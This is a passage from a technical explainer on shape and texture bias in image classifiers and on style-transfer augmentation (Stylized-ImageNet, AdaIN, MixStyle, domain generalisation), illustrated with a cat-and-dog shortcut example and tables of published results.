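With 20 ImageNet classes and a 4 × 4 grid, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs kept 67.2% accuracy, while one first trained on outlines of the same photographs kept 34.1%. The second network also relied more on shape in the cue-conflict test, naming the shape in 155 of 400 images, compared with 63 for the first.

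A low score is ambiguous, though, because shuffling also creates hard seams between the pieces and mixes background into the object, and either could make a network fail. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for layout directly. It uses an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it names both animals. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 tries. Networks that can only process small neighbourhoods scored near chance, so the seams don't reveal the answer.

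Two vision transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% and 75.0%, scored 23.6% and 77.8% on these anagrams. Across 86 networks, the anagram score correlated moderately with shape bias (0.64). Methods known to raise shape bias, including training on restyled images, hardly changed the anagram score. This result fits the suspicion that some networks with a high shape bias are worse at using texture without being much better at using shape.

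In the cat-and-dog problem, shuffling preserves pencil lines, so a classifier that uses only the style rule will still score about 95% on shuffled pictures from the original mix. If a network does as well on shuffled animals as on whole ones, it probably isn't using the animal's form. A large drop shows that the network uses the form, but it may be using the pencil lines as well.

### Testing on the flipped group

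With ordinary pictures, accuracy on photographed cats and drawn dogs is the most direct evidence of whether pencil lines still make the model more likely to answer "cat". The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical of a remedy that has mostly worked.

| Test group | Share of the collection | Accuracy before restyling | Accuracy after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn cats | 47.5% | 99% | 94% |
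| Photographed cats | 2.5% | 40% | 88% |
| Drawn dogs | 2.5% | 44% | 86% |
| Photographed dogs | 47.5% | 98% | 93% |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **95.7%** | **93.2%** |
| **Worst group** | | **40%** | **86%** |

Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that restyling had done harm. Worst-group accuracy, meanwhile, more than doubled.

The network probably still uses the medium, drawing or photograph, as a cue after restyling. Drawn cats still score 6 points higher than photographed cats, but drawn dogs score 7 points lower than photographed dogs. A difference in difficulty between the media is a less likely explanation, because it would shift the scores for both animals in the same direction.

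Small groups make these numbers unreliable. If the collector holds back 200 of the 2,000 pictures at random, only about five will be photos of cats, and each one moves the group's score by 20 points. At an accuracy of around 80%, each group needs roughly 60 pictures for a margin of error of ±10 points.

Waterbirds, the standard example, avoids this problem. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in the validation and test sets Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, so that the groups with mismatched backgrounds are large enough to score. To make the average accuracy reflect the training data, they weight each of the four groups by its share of the training set.

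The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on its worst group had gone through the training data 300 times. After one pass, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

A good score on a group applies only to the particular pictures in it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. Most methods then did notably worse on their worst group, and one that had led on the original test fell by about 34.7%. Similarly, a good score on a flipped group made up entirely of tabby cats on sofas would not show how well a model handles other cat pictures.

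A network can also score equally in all four groups and still use a shortcut. In the earlier example with 80% of the pictures restyled, all four groups would score 70%. Detecting the remaining shortcut requires the network's probabilities as well as its final answers.

### Holding out whole styles

To test the separate claim that the network generalises better, researchers use pictures in a style that was not used in training. They usually train on all styles but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each style. They normally train several networks with different settings, such as how fast to adjust the weights, and keep the best. How they choose the best network can change the result more than the method they are studying.

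Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured this with DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets and nine training methods. They tried 20 random settings for every method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They chose among the networks in three ways, based on accuracy on different pictures: new pictures from the training domains, pictures from each training domain when it was left out of training, or pictures from the test domain.

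Choosing models using the test domain rather than the training domains raised average accuracy by about two points. The effect was much larger on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label varies between domains. Accuracy there rose from 52.0% to 58.5% with ordinary training, and from 51.8% to 70.2% with invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features on which the same classifier works in every training domain. Invariant risk minimisation therefore appears no better than ordinary training when models are chosen using the training domains, but nearly 12 points better when they are chosen using the test domain.

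These gains came from choosing networks using information about a domain that was supposed to be unknown. They weren't due to luck, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose networks on one part of the test domain and scored them on another. When researchers choose and score networks on the same pictures, luck also raises the scores. If 20 equally good networks have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them will score about 3.7 points too high on average.

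Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers disclose any choice made using the test domain and limit how often they consult it. Under each of the three ways of choosing a model, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. On the photographic datasets, their ordinary training already included random colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale, which is a mild form of style augmentation.

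As the coloured digits show, validation pictures from the training domains contain the shortcut too, so choosing a network by its accuracy on them favours networks that use it. One solution is to keep two separate sets of pictures in which the shortcut is reversed, one for choosing the network and one for the final score. Researchers working on Waterbirds commonly choose settings by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set, which is reasonable when the cue is known. For new styles, the cat-and-dog collector could use woodcuts to choose a network and keep embroidery for a single test at the end.

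### Does shape bias predict generalisation?

If shape bias predicted accuracy on new styles, measuring it could replace some of this work. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Earlier studies had compared networks with different architectures, so they couldn't separate the effect of shape bias from the effect of architecture.

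Shape bias did not predict generalisation overall. A higher shape bias correlated strongly with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches, cartoons, paintings and restyled photographs, it went with moderately better accuracy among most networks. The exception was networks trained on images with tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes, which did best on these styles when their shape bias was around 0.5. These results give some support for using shape bias as a rough sign of how well a network will handle new styles, but the correlation can't show that the bias causes the better accuracy.

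Mummadi and colleagues found that a model can rely more on shape without becoming more robust to image damage. Training on outlines raised the number of shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images from 11 to 46, but accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage fell from 64.7% to 62.0%.

The newer comparison by Kim and colleagues helps explain why studies disagree. On the original cue-conflict images, networks that preferred texture had higher ImageNet accuracy when only the training varied, but networks that preferred shape did when only the architecture varied. When they measured the use of each cue separately on their own images, ResNet-50s with higher accuracy were better at using both shape and texture. That seems more sensible than treating the two cues as competing, though the result concerns accuracy on ordinary photographs, not on unfamiliar styles.

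### When is a style shortcut gone?

The best way to test whether the link between drawings and cats still affects a classifier is to show it the same animal as a photograph and as a drawing, and compare the log-odds it gives to "cat". If the link no longer affects it, changing the medium alone shouldn't change the log-odds. In the simplified model, they shift by 5.9 (twice the 2.94 that the medium contributes) for a classifier trained on the original collection, and still shift by about 0.7 when 80% of the pictures are restyled. For a photographed cat whose shape correctly suggests a cat, that smaller shift would raise the probability of "cat" from 62% to 77% when the photograph is redrawn, without changing the classifier's answer.

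The drawings in these pairs shouldn't come from the tool that produced the training images, because the network may have learned to ignore that particular tool's effects. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues used one style-transfer method to restyle their training images and another to make the cue-conflict images. Artificial drawings may still lack something that real drawings have, so the paired test needs to be supplemented with real photographs of cats and real drawings of dogs. There should be at least 60 of each, preferably several hundred, and none should have been used to train or choose the network.

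The untreated network has to fail both tests. If it passes one, that test can't detect the shortcut, and a pass by the treated network isn't evidence that the treatment worked. If enough real pictures exist, training a third network on a collection where cats and dogs appear equally often in each medium also helps, because its scores show how well a network can do without the shortcut.

Tests with shuffled patches or outlines can then show whether the network now uses the animal's shape. A network that ignores the medium might instead rely on the blank paper behind the animal, and the paired test won't reveal this if the restyling leaves the background unchanged. A held-out style is needed only to show that the network also works on media it wasn't trained on.

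All of these tests should be repeated on several training runs that start from different random weights, and the result of each run should be reported. A reasonable standard is that the average shift in log-odds is close to zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out any effect that would matter in use. The gap between drawings and photographs should also no longer reverse between cats and dogs.

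## Restyling the training images with paintings

The best-known version of the remedy redraws every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. Geirhos and colleagues, who devised the cue-conflict test, built this dataset, *Stylized-ImageNet*, to see whether a network would learn shape once texture no longer predicted the label. They needed a style-transfer method fast enough to process more than a million images.

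### How the restyling works

Early neural style transfer adjusted a picture's pixels over hundreds of steps until it had the textures of one image and the layout of another. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed that approach at about 14 seconds for a picture 256 pixels wide. Their own method took 0.027 seconds on the same graphics card. At those speeds, restyling 1.2 million images would take about 200 days with the earlier approach and about nine hours with theirs.

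Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) first passes both images through an encoder, made up of the early layers of a VGG-19 network trained to classify photographs. The encoder outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly some pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, appears at each position in the image.

The next step replaces the statistics of the photograph's channels with those of the painting. If *x* is a channel of the photograph and *y* is the same channel of the painting, then

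*AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)*,

where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation over all positions in the channel. Suppose the brushstroke channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in a photograph of a cat, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in a painting. A position with the value 3 in the photograph becomes 2 × (3 − 2) / 1 + 5 = 7, and a position with the value 1 becomes 3. The cat picture now has as much brushwork as the painting, but the strongest responses are still where they were in the photograph. The layout survives because the formula never moves a value from one position to another.

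Finally, a decoder network turns the altered channels back into pixels. Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings to minimise

*content loss + λ × style loss*.

The content loss is the distance between the altered channels and the channels that the encoder computes from the finished picture. The style loss adds up the differences in mean and standard deviation between the finished picture and the painting, at four depths of the encoder. Users can also weaken the effect by giving the decoder a blend,

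*(1 − α) · x + α · AdaIN(x, y)*,

where *α* = 0 approximately rebuilds the photograph and *α* = 1 applies the style at full strength.

Huang and Belongie argue that two numbers per channel, the mean and the variance, are enough to represent an image's style. Their evidence comes from an older kind of layer that resets these statistics for each image and was known to speed up the training of style-transfer networks. The layer still helped a lot when all the training images had the same contrast, but much less when they all had roughly the same style. This suggests that the statistics represent more of an image's style than its contrast.

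AdaIN changes how much of each pattern a picture contains, but not how the patterns are arranged, so it disguises textures better than it disguises the medium. If the cat-and-dog collector applied it to a pencil drawing, the thin outlines would probably remain outlines, and the blank paper would remain a large uniform area, now with a painted surface. A network might then be able to tell which paintings started out as drawings and use that to identify cats, since most of the drawings were of cats.

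### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues used 79,434 paintings from a public collection called Painter by Numbers. They restyled each ImageNet picture once, at full strength, with a painting chosen at random regardless of the picture's class, so the painting's style gives no information about the label. On average, each painting supplied the style for about 15 training images from across the 1,000 classes. No photograph keeps its original texture, which corresponds to *q* = 1 in the earlier calculations.

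To check that restyling had removed the objects' original textures, the researchers used BagNets, which are modified ResNet-50s that can only combine evidence from small patches of an image. They trained and tested each network on the same collection and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Largest patch the network can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
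|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Small patches are enough to classify most ordinary photographs but few restyled ones. Accuracy from patches of restyled images is still above the 0.5% expected from random guessing, so some local information remains. The ordinary ResNet-50 also lost 14 points, so the restyling probably made some objects themselves harder to recognise.

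The ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the one trained on photographs. It also gave more shape answers on silhouettes filled with another object's texture, which Geirhos and colleagues made without style transfer. The shift toward shape therefore doesn't depend entirely on how style transfer makes pictures look.

The network trained on restyled images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the network trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on restyled images. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. But they had started all their networks from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this gave better results, so the first network had learned from ordinary photographs before it was trained on restyled ones.

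However, its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the best guess, was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for ordinary training. Part of the drop may come from the mismatch between paintings and photographs, and part from discarding useful textures, such as fur and feathers, that help identify animals. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) found that shape-biased networks did better on sketches and other renditions of objects, while texture-biased networks did better on pictures of textures and materials. Networks trained to use both cues did well on both kinds of picture.

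To recover the lost accuracy, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on the photographs and the restyled pictures together. After 45 passes through the combined set, it scored 74.59% on ImageNet. They then fine-tuned it by training it at a lower learning rate for another 60 passes through the photographs alone. The resulting network, Shape-ResNet, reached 76.72%, which is 0.59 points better than a standard pretrained ResNet-50. The standard network had none of these extra passes, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

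### Did the change of cue survive?

The name Shape-ResNet suggests a network that prefers shape. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a later paper by two of the same researchers, lists the shape biases of the networks from the original study as 20.5%, 21.4%, 34.7% and 81.4%, without matching them to the networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the same four values with the training data for each. In the table below, the shape biases and ImageNet-R scores come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the rest come from Geirhos and colleagues. ImageNet-R is a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The detection score measures how well a network finds objects in a picture after further training for that task. The corruption error summarises mistakes on pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and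 similar damage, so lower is better.

| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 76.13% | 23.8% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled | 81.4% | 60.18% | 26.9% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.59% | 27.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs | 20.5% | 76.72% | 25.6% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

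Fine-tuning on photographs reversed Shape-ResNet's shift from texture to shape, leaving it with a slightly stronger preference for texture than the network that had never trained on a restyled picture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports an even larger reversal in the 81% network, which chose texture 79.7% of the time after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

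Training on the original and restyled images together preserved only a little of the shift away from texture. Of the answers that matched either cue, about two thirds still matched the texture. One would expect this when the new styles are recognisable, because texture still predicted the label in the unaltered half of the training set.

If the cat-and-dog collector ends training with a round on the original 2,000 pictures, the model could relearn the style rule, as it could in two-stage training on generated and then real images. In any final round, cats and dogs should therefore appear equally often in each medium.

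Shape-ResNet kept some benefits of the restyled pictures, even though it had the lowest shape bias in the table. Its detection score was the best of the four, and its corruption error was 2.9 points lower than the ordinary network's. Joint training alone lowered that error by 7.4 points. The network with the highest shape bias did not have the best score on any other measure. It made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network on noisy pictures but more on blurred ones, and on average it was slightly worse. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail, which may have taught the network to depend on sharp edges.

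Higher shape bias went with more human-like answers. *Beyond accuracy* measured how closely each network's pattern of right and wrong answers on cue-conflict images matched people's, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.07 for the ordinary network to 0.20 for the one trained only on restyled pictures, which is still low.

### Separating robustness from shape

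Training on restyled pictures does two things at once. It makes the object's texture useless as a cue, and it exposes the network to a much greater variety of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues credited the gains in robustness to shape. Mummadi and colleagues tested this by building training sets that separate the two effects. They used 20 ImageNet classes with 25,784 training pictures, and trained a ResNet-18 on each of the following:

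- **Photographs**, unaltered.
- **Stylised photographs**, made with random paintings as in Stylized-ImageNet.
- **Edge maps**, black-and-white outlines that an edge-detection network extracted from the photographs. These have no texture or colour.
- **Stylised edges**, which are edge maps restyled with paintings. They have plenty of texture, but none of it comes from the object.
- **Superpositions**, in which each picture is an equal blend of a photograph and its stylised edges, so the object's own texture still shows through.

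A sixth network learned from edge maps first and from stylised photographs afterwards.

Every network except the one trained only on photographs first made 75 passes through its special pictures, then 75 more through equal numbers of special pictures and photographs. The sixth network switched to stylised photographs for the second stage. Edge maps and stylised edges look so unlike photographs that training on them together with photographs hurt accuracy, so Mummadi and colleagues gave them only a hundredth of the weight of photographs in the second stage. All the networks ended up with about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences on damaged pictures are unlikely to reflect a difference in general ability.

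Mummadi and colleagues also devised a way to vary style inside the network, which they call *style randomisation*. At four points in the ResNet-18, it changes each channel *X* to

*X̂ = σ̂ · (X − μ) / σ + μ̂*,

where *σ̂* is a random number between 0.1 and 1 and *μ̂* is a random number between −1 and 1. This is the AdaIN formula with random numbers in place of a painting's statistics. It needs no paintings and no decoder, because the altered channels go straight to the next layer of the classifier.

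Applying style randomisation to a network trained only on photographs raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 86. Accuracy on photographs cut into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled fell from 67.2% to 42.0%, which also suggests that the network relied more on layout. Style blending, an earlier method that mixes the statistics of different training pictures instead of drawing random statistics, gave 82 shape answers and 51.3% accuracy on the shuffled photographs. On the 100 images where the network could name either the shape or the texture, style randomisation had a larger effect on texture answers, which fell from 39 to 20, than on shape answers, which rose from 11 to 18.

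The main comparison used these 100 images and accuracy on damaged pictures, averaged over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The shape share below is the usual shape bias, calculated from the counts.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape share | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
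| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edges | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Superpositions | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The edge-map network relied more on shape than the photograph network but was less robust, which is evidence against Geirhos and colleagues' explanation. Its counts match those of a version that also had style randomisation, while the photograph network's counts match those of a version without it, so the edge-map network was less robust despite what seems to have been an extra advantage. The superposition network was the most robust of all, although it gave fewer shape answers than any other network except the one trained on photographs.

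Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers, which puts edge maps ahead of stylised photographs. The shape share reverses that order because the stylised network almost never named the texture. Neither measure strongly supports the idea that shape bias explains accuracy on damaged pictures. Across the six networks, that accuracy has essentially no correlation with the number of shape answers and a correlation of about 0.4 with the shape share, which is weak evidence from so few networks. Whether the training pictures had painted styles predicts accuracy much better. All four networks trained with style transfer scored above 71%, while the two trained without it scored below 65%.

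Mummadi and colleagues conclude that restyling improves robustness because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that the extra shape bias is a by-product. They think it works best when the pictures vary a lot but still resemble natural images. The superpositions fit this account, and accuracy fell when the blend contained too much of either the photograph or the stylised edges. The sixth network fits it less well, because it finished its training on the same stylised photographs as the second network but scored six points lower. Its early training on edge maps seems to have done lasting harm. Paintings weren't essential, since borrowing styles from other photographs in the training set improved robustness nearly as much.

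Mummadi and colleagues found the same result for edge maps when they repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121, a MobileNetV2 and a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation. In every case the edge-map network gave more shape answers than the photograph network but was less accurate on damaged pictures, by between half a point and seven points. Superpositions had a small lead over stylised photographs in the original comparison, but stylised photographs were slightly ahead in all four repeats. With 200 classes, training on edge maps before stylised training raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on damaged pictures from 52.4% to 47.7%.

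The experiment shows that a network can become much more robust with only a modest increase in shape answers. It can't exclude a benefit from recognising an object's overall form, because edge maps may teach a more fragile kind of shape. Noise creates false edges and blur removes real ones, so a network that learned from clean outlines might fail for reasons that wouldn't affect one that recognised overall form.

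Damaged pictures are therefore a poor test of whether a shortcut is gone, although they are easy to make and restyling usually improves the score. Adding noise to a photo of a cat doesn't make its style any more likely to point to the wrong label. The superposition network was the most robust of the six, but more than a third of its matching answers still matched texture.

### What the network had already learned

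The texture preference returns easily, which raises the question of what stylised training changes. It might teach a network to detect shapes that it couldn't detect before, or it might mostly increase the influence of shape features the network already had.

Mummadi and colleagues retrained only the normalisation layers of the photograph network on stylised photographs. These layers rescale each channel and add a constant to it, so retraining them can strengthen or weaken a pattern detector without changing the pattern it detects. The retrained network gave 130 shape answers out of 400, up from 63, compared with 144 after full training on stylised photographs. Texture answers fell from 39 to 13 out of 100, and accuracy on stylised photographs rose from 42.0% to 68.0%.

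The same procedure worked for damaged pictures. Retraining the normalisation layers on blurred photographs raised accuracy on such photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network had trained on the same kind of damage it faced in the test, so this is not a fair test of robustness, and Mummadi and colleagues present it only as a way to study the network's features. They conclude that ordinary training produces shape features and robust features but gives them little weight. The evidence is strong but not decisive, because changing the scale and constant in every normalisation layer also changes which signals pass through the network, and many such changes together may create combinations of features that didn't exist before.

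*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found similar evidence by freezing an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and training a simple classifier on the output of one of its last layers. For cue-conflict images, this classifier identified the texture 80.9% of the time and the shape 66.2% of the time, so that late layer still contains a good deal of information about shape, though the network seldom uses it.

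Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the final layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which combines the finished features into a score for each class. Retraining it on Stylized-ImageNet raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, almost exactly what joint training of the whole network had achieved. The retraining took minutes on one graphics card once the features had been computed. ImageNet accuracy dropped to 65.1%, but retraining on both photographs and restyled pictures kept it at 74.5%, with a shape bias of 30.6%.

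Training only a new final layer fell far short of the 81.4% reached by training every layer on restyled pictures, so some of the change must happen earlier in the network. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how much of each layer's output encodes shape, and found that training on restyled pictures mainly affects the last two stages of a ResNet-50.

If stylised training works largely by reweighting existing features, that would explain why fine-tuning on photographs undid it. The texture features were probably still there, and a small adjustment could make them dominant again. Kirichenko and colleagues give a similar explanation for Shape-ResNet. Its good detection score suggests that it had learned better shape features, even though its final layer favoured texture.

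Retraining only the final layer can also reduce a network's reliance on a known shortcut. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network normally, then fitted a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Someone with a cat-and-dog classifier could try this with a balanced set of drawings and photographs before restyling anything. The pictures should be new to the network, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training pictures worked considerably less well.

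Reweighting can only help if the network has already learned the right features. On the visual anagrams described earlier, where stylised training made hardly any difference, Doshi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised both objects in only 16.7% of the pairs. Even its final layers represented two pictures made from the same patches as more alike than two pictures of the same kind of animal made from different patches. The highest-scoring networks were vision transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text.

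## Choosing the source, number and proportion of styles

Stylized-ImageNet used styles from nearly 80,000 paintings and contained no unaltered photographs. Later experiments varied the source, number and proportion of styles separately, and most tested networks on a domain left out of training. The settings that best help networks handle new styles can be poor at stopping them from associating a style with a class, such as pencil lines with cats.

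### Where the styles come from

A training set with several domains can supply its own styles. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (Somavarapu, Ma and Kira, 2020) used AdaIN to compare style sources on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A ResNet-18 averaged about 84.6% accuracy on the left-out domain whether the styles came from an outside set of paintings or from the other training domains. The average was 83.5% when each image took its style from its own domain.

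The domain that supplied the styles mattered more for some tests. On sketches, a network scored 79.6% with styles from cartoons alone and 74.0% with styles from photographs alone. On paintings the order reversed, with 83.3% for photographs and 78.2% for cartoons. Using every available domain came close to the best result each time, so it is a sensible default when it isn't known what the new pictures will look like.

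The cat-and-dog collection has 1,000 drawings and 1,000 photographs, so a style taken from a random picture is a drawing style half of the time, for both cats and dogs. If the software took styles only from pictures of the same animal, 95% of the styles given to cats would come from drawings, and the shortcut would remain.

Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues (2018), in *Style Augmentation*, found a way to generate styles without choosing a painting for each image. Their style-transfer network describes a style by a vector of 100 numbers, which normally come from a second network that examines a painting. They drew the numbers at random instead, from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the vectors of real paintings. The style applied to a picture *c* is

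*z = α · (random vector) + (1 − α) · P(c)*,

where *P(c)* describes the picture's own style, so *α* = 0 leaves the picture almost unchanged. Restyling took about 2 milliseconds per image. Like AdaIN with paintings, it changes colour, contrast and texture but keeps the layout.

MixStyle, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, changes the style inside the classifier and never produces a restyled picture. It pairs each image in a training batch with another one and blends the means and standard deviations of their channels:

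*σ<sub>new</sub> = λσ + (1 − λ)σ′* and *μ<sub>new</sub> = λμ + (1 − λ)μ′*,

where *σ′* and *μ′* belong to the partner and *λ* is a random number, usually close to 0 or 1. On PACS, MixStyle raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8% with random partners, and to 83.7% with partners from a different domain. Partners from the same domain gave only 80.4%.

These gains came from mixing after the first three of the network's four blocks. Mixing after the last block as well cut accuracy to 75.6%, lower than without any mixing. Zhou and colleagues explain that the statistics at that depth mostly carry content, so mixing them gives an image some features of another class but keeps its original label.

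MixStyle's default settings would leave much of the cat-and-dog shortcut in place. The method is active half of the time, and *λ* gives the partner's style more weight in half of those cases, so about a quarter of the images mostly take on their partner's style at any one layer. With random partners, style would still agree with the label in about 84% of cases, down from 95%. If every partner came from the other medium, agreement would fall to 72.5%. Swapping the statistics of half the images with such partners would lower it to 50%, but the pencil outlines would remain.

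*Random convolutions* change an image's style without using paintings or a style-transfer network. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) passed images through filters with random weights, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the colours in a small square around it. A filter one pixel wide changes only the colours, while one seven pixels wide also scrambles finer detail. The same filter applies everywhere in the image, so areas that looked alike still do, and large shapes remain recognisable.

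An AlexNet trained on ImageNet with these random filters scored 18.1% on sketches, compared with 10.3% without them and 17.6% for an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet. On this test, random filters worked about as well as paintings. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that large filters can distort the content and that a single filter provides little variety.

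None of these methods can turn a pencil drawing into a convincing photograph, but text-guided diffusion editing comes closer. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in steps, guided by a written prompt. To edit an existing picture, the software can add noise to it and then have the model remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "a photograph of a cat". Adding more noise allows a bigger change of medium but preserves less of the original animal.

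ALIA uses a language model to write editing prompts from captions of the training pictures, and a classifier to help filter out failed edits. DIDEX uses diffusion editing to restyle street scenes from a video game. These methods can change the medium, lighting, weather or background, but they may change other things too, so someone has to check for faulty edits.

### Ten thousand styles against fifteen

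Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, ran the most direct test of how many styles to use and what kind. They trained networks on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested them on three datasets of real street photographs: BDD100K, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class, here one of 19 such as road, person or bus. The score for each class is its *intersection over union*,

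*pixels that both the network and the true labels assign to the class ÷ pixels that either assigns to it*.

If a picture contains 100 bus pixels and the network marks 80 pixels as bus, 60 of them correctly, the intersection over union for the bus class is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 50%. *Mean intersection over union* (mIoU) is the average of this score over all classes.

Eisenhardt and colleagues began with a ResNet-18 and used AdaIN to restyle each game image once, with one of 15 paintings. This improved on training with unaltered images, but colour distortion, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, did about as well. Making three versions of each image from the same 15 paintings helped more. Making one version of each image from a pool of 10,000 paintings helped most, and clearly beat colour distortion. This may be because a network can learn 15 styles separately,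 which is much harder with 10,000.

They then added other changes to the large pool. The table shows mIoU averaged over the three real datasets.

| Training images | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Unaltered game images | 23.12 |
| One restyled version each, from 10,000 styles | 32.45 |
| The same, plus colour distortion | 32.89 |
| The same, plus 20% unaltered images | 32.97 |
| Several restyled versions each | 32.92 |
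| Several versions, plus 20% unaltered images | 33.83 |
| Several versions, unaltered images and colour distortion | 34.41 |

The large pool accounts for 9.3 of the 11.3 points gained. Each of the other changes added only roughly half a point on its own, about as much as scores varied between training runs. Their combined gain of two points is more convincing than the individual gains.

Earlier work suggested choosing paintings by how complex their textures are. Eisenhardt and colleagues sorted the paintings into three levels of complexity and sampled 10,000 from each. The scores were 32.10 for low, 32.17 for medium and 32.21 for high complexity, so sorting a large pool seems unnecessary. With three runs per setting and standard deviations of up to 0.94, the experiment could have missed a difference of about a point. Complexity might also matter more in a pool of 15, where one unsuitable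 painting affects many images.

Paintings also worked better than styles taken from the real test datasets. This is surprising, because those styles gave the network information about the images it would be tested on. Eisenhardt and colleagues attribute the result to paintings being more varied. Styles from other game images came fairly close to paintings, but their results varied more between runs.

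The full recipe raised a ResNet-101's score from 30.48 to 41.41. Three other methods scored higher (SAN-SAW 42.4, WildNet 44.9 and DIDEX 47.5), but they also change the training procedure or add components and losses, so DIDEX's lead doesn't show that diffusion edits are a better source of styles than paintings.

The recipe also worked for a vision transformer. In a separate comparison of two networks of similar size, the transformer's score rose from 35.14 to 40.00 and a ResNet-50's rose from 31.46 to 40.68. Colour distortion alone provided about 70% of the ResNet's gain but 27% of the transformer's. Umakantha and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, their style augmentation gave the vision transformer its best accuracy, while mixtures of ordinary augmentations worked best for ResNet-50.

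All these scores measure transfer from the game to real streets, not the removal of a known shortcut. Eisenhardt and colleagues didn't test the networks on images in which a cue pointed to the wrong class, such as a road with the texture of grass. The networks may have stopped relying on the game's asphalt texture, or they may have learned that asphalt can have many textures.

### Several styles within one picture

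A restyled picture normally has one style throughout. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) divided each Cityscapes photograph into as many as 32 irregular cells and restyled each with a different painting. The cell borders cut across objects, so a sudden change of texture no longer reliably marks the edge of a car or a person.

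They trained a CNN and a transformer from scratch and tested them on unaltered Cityscapes photographs. They also calculated a shape score from 0 to 1, which compares performance on pictures with smoothed textures to performance on pictures with shuffled pieces. A higher score means the model relies more on shape.

| Training images | CNN: mIoU | CNN: shape score | Transformer: mIoU | Transformer: shape score |
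|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74.4 | 0.48 | 67.8 | 0.65 |
| One style per picture | 59.9 | 0.77 | 59.2 | 0.81 |
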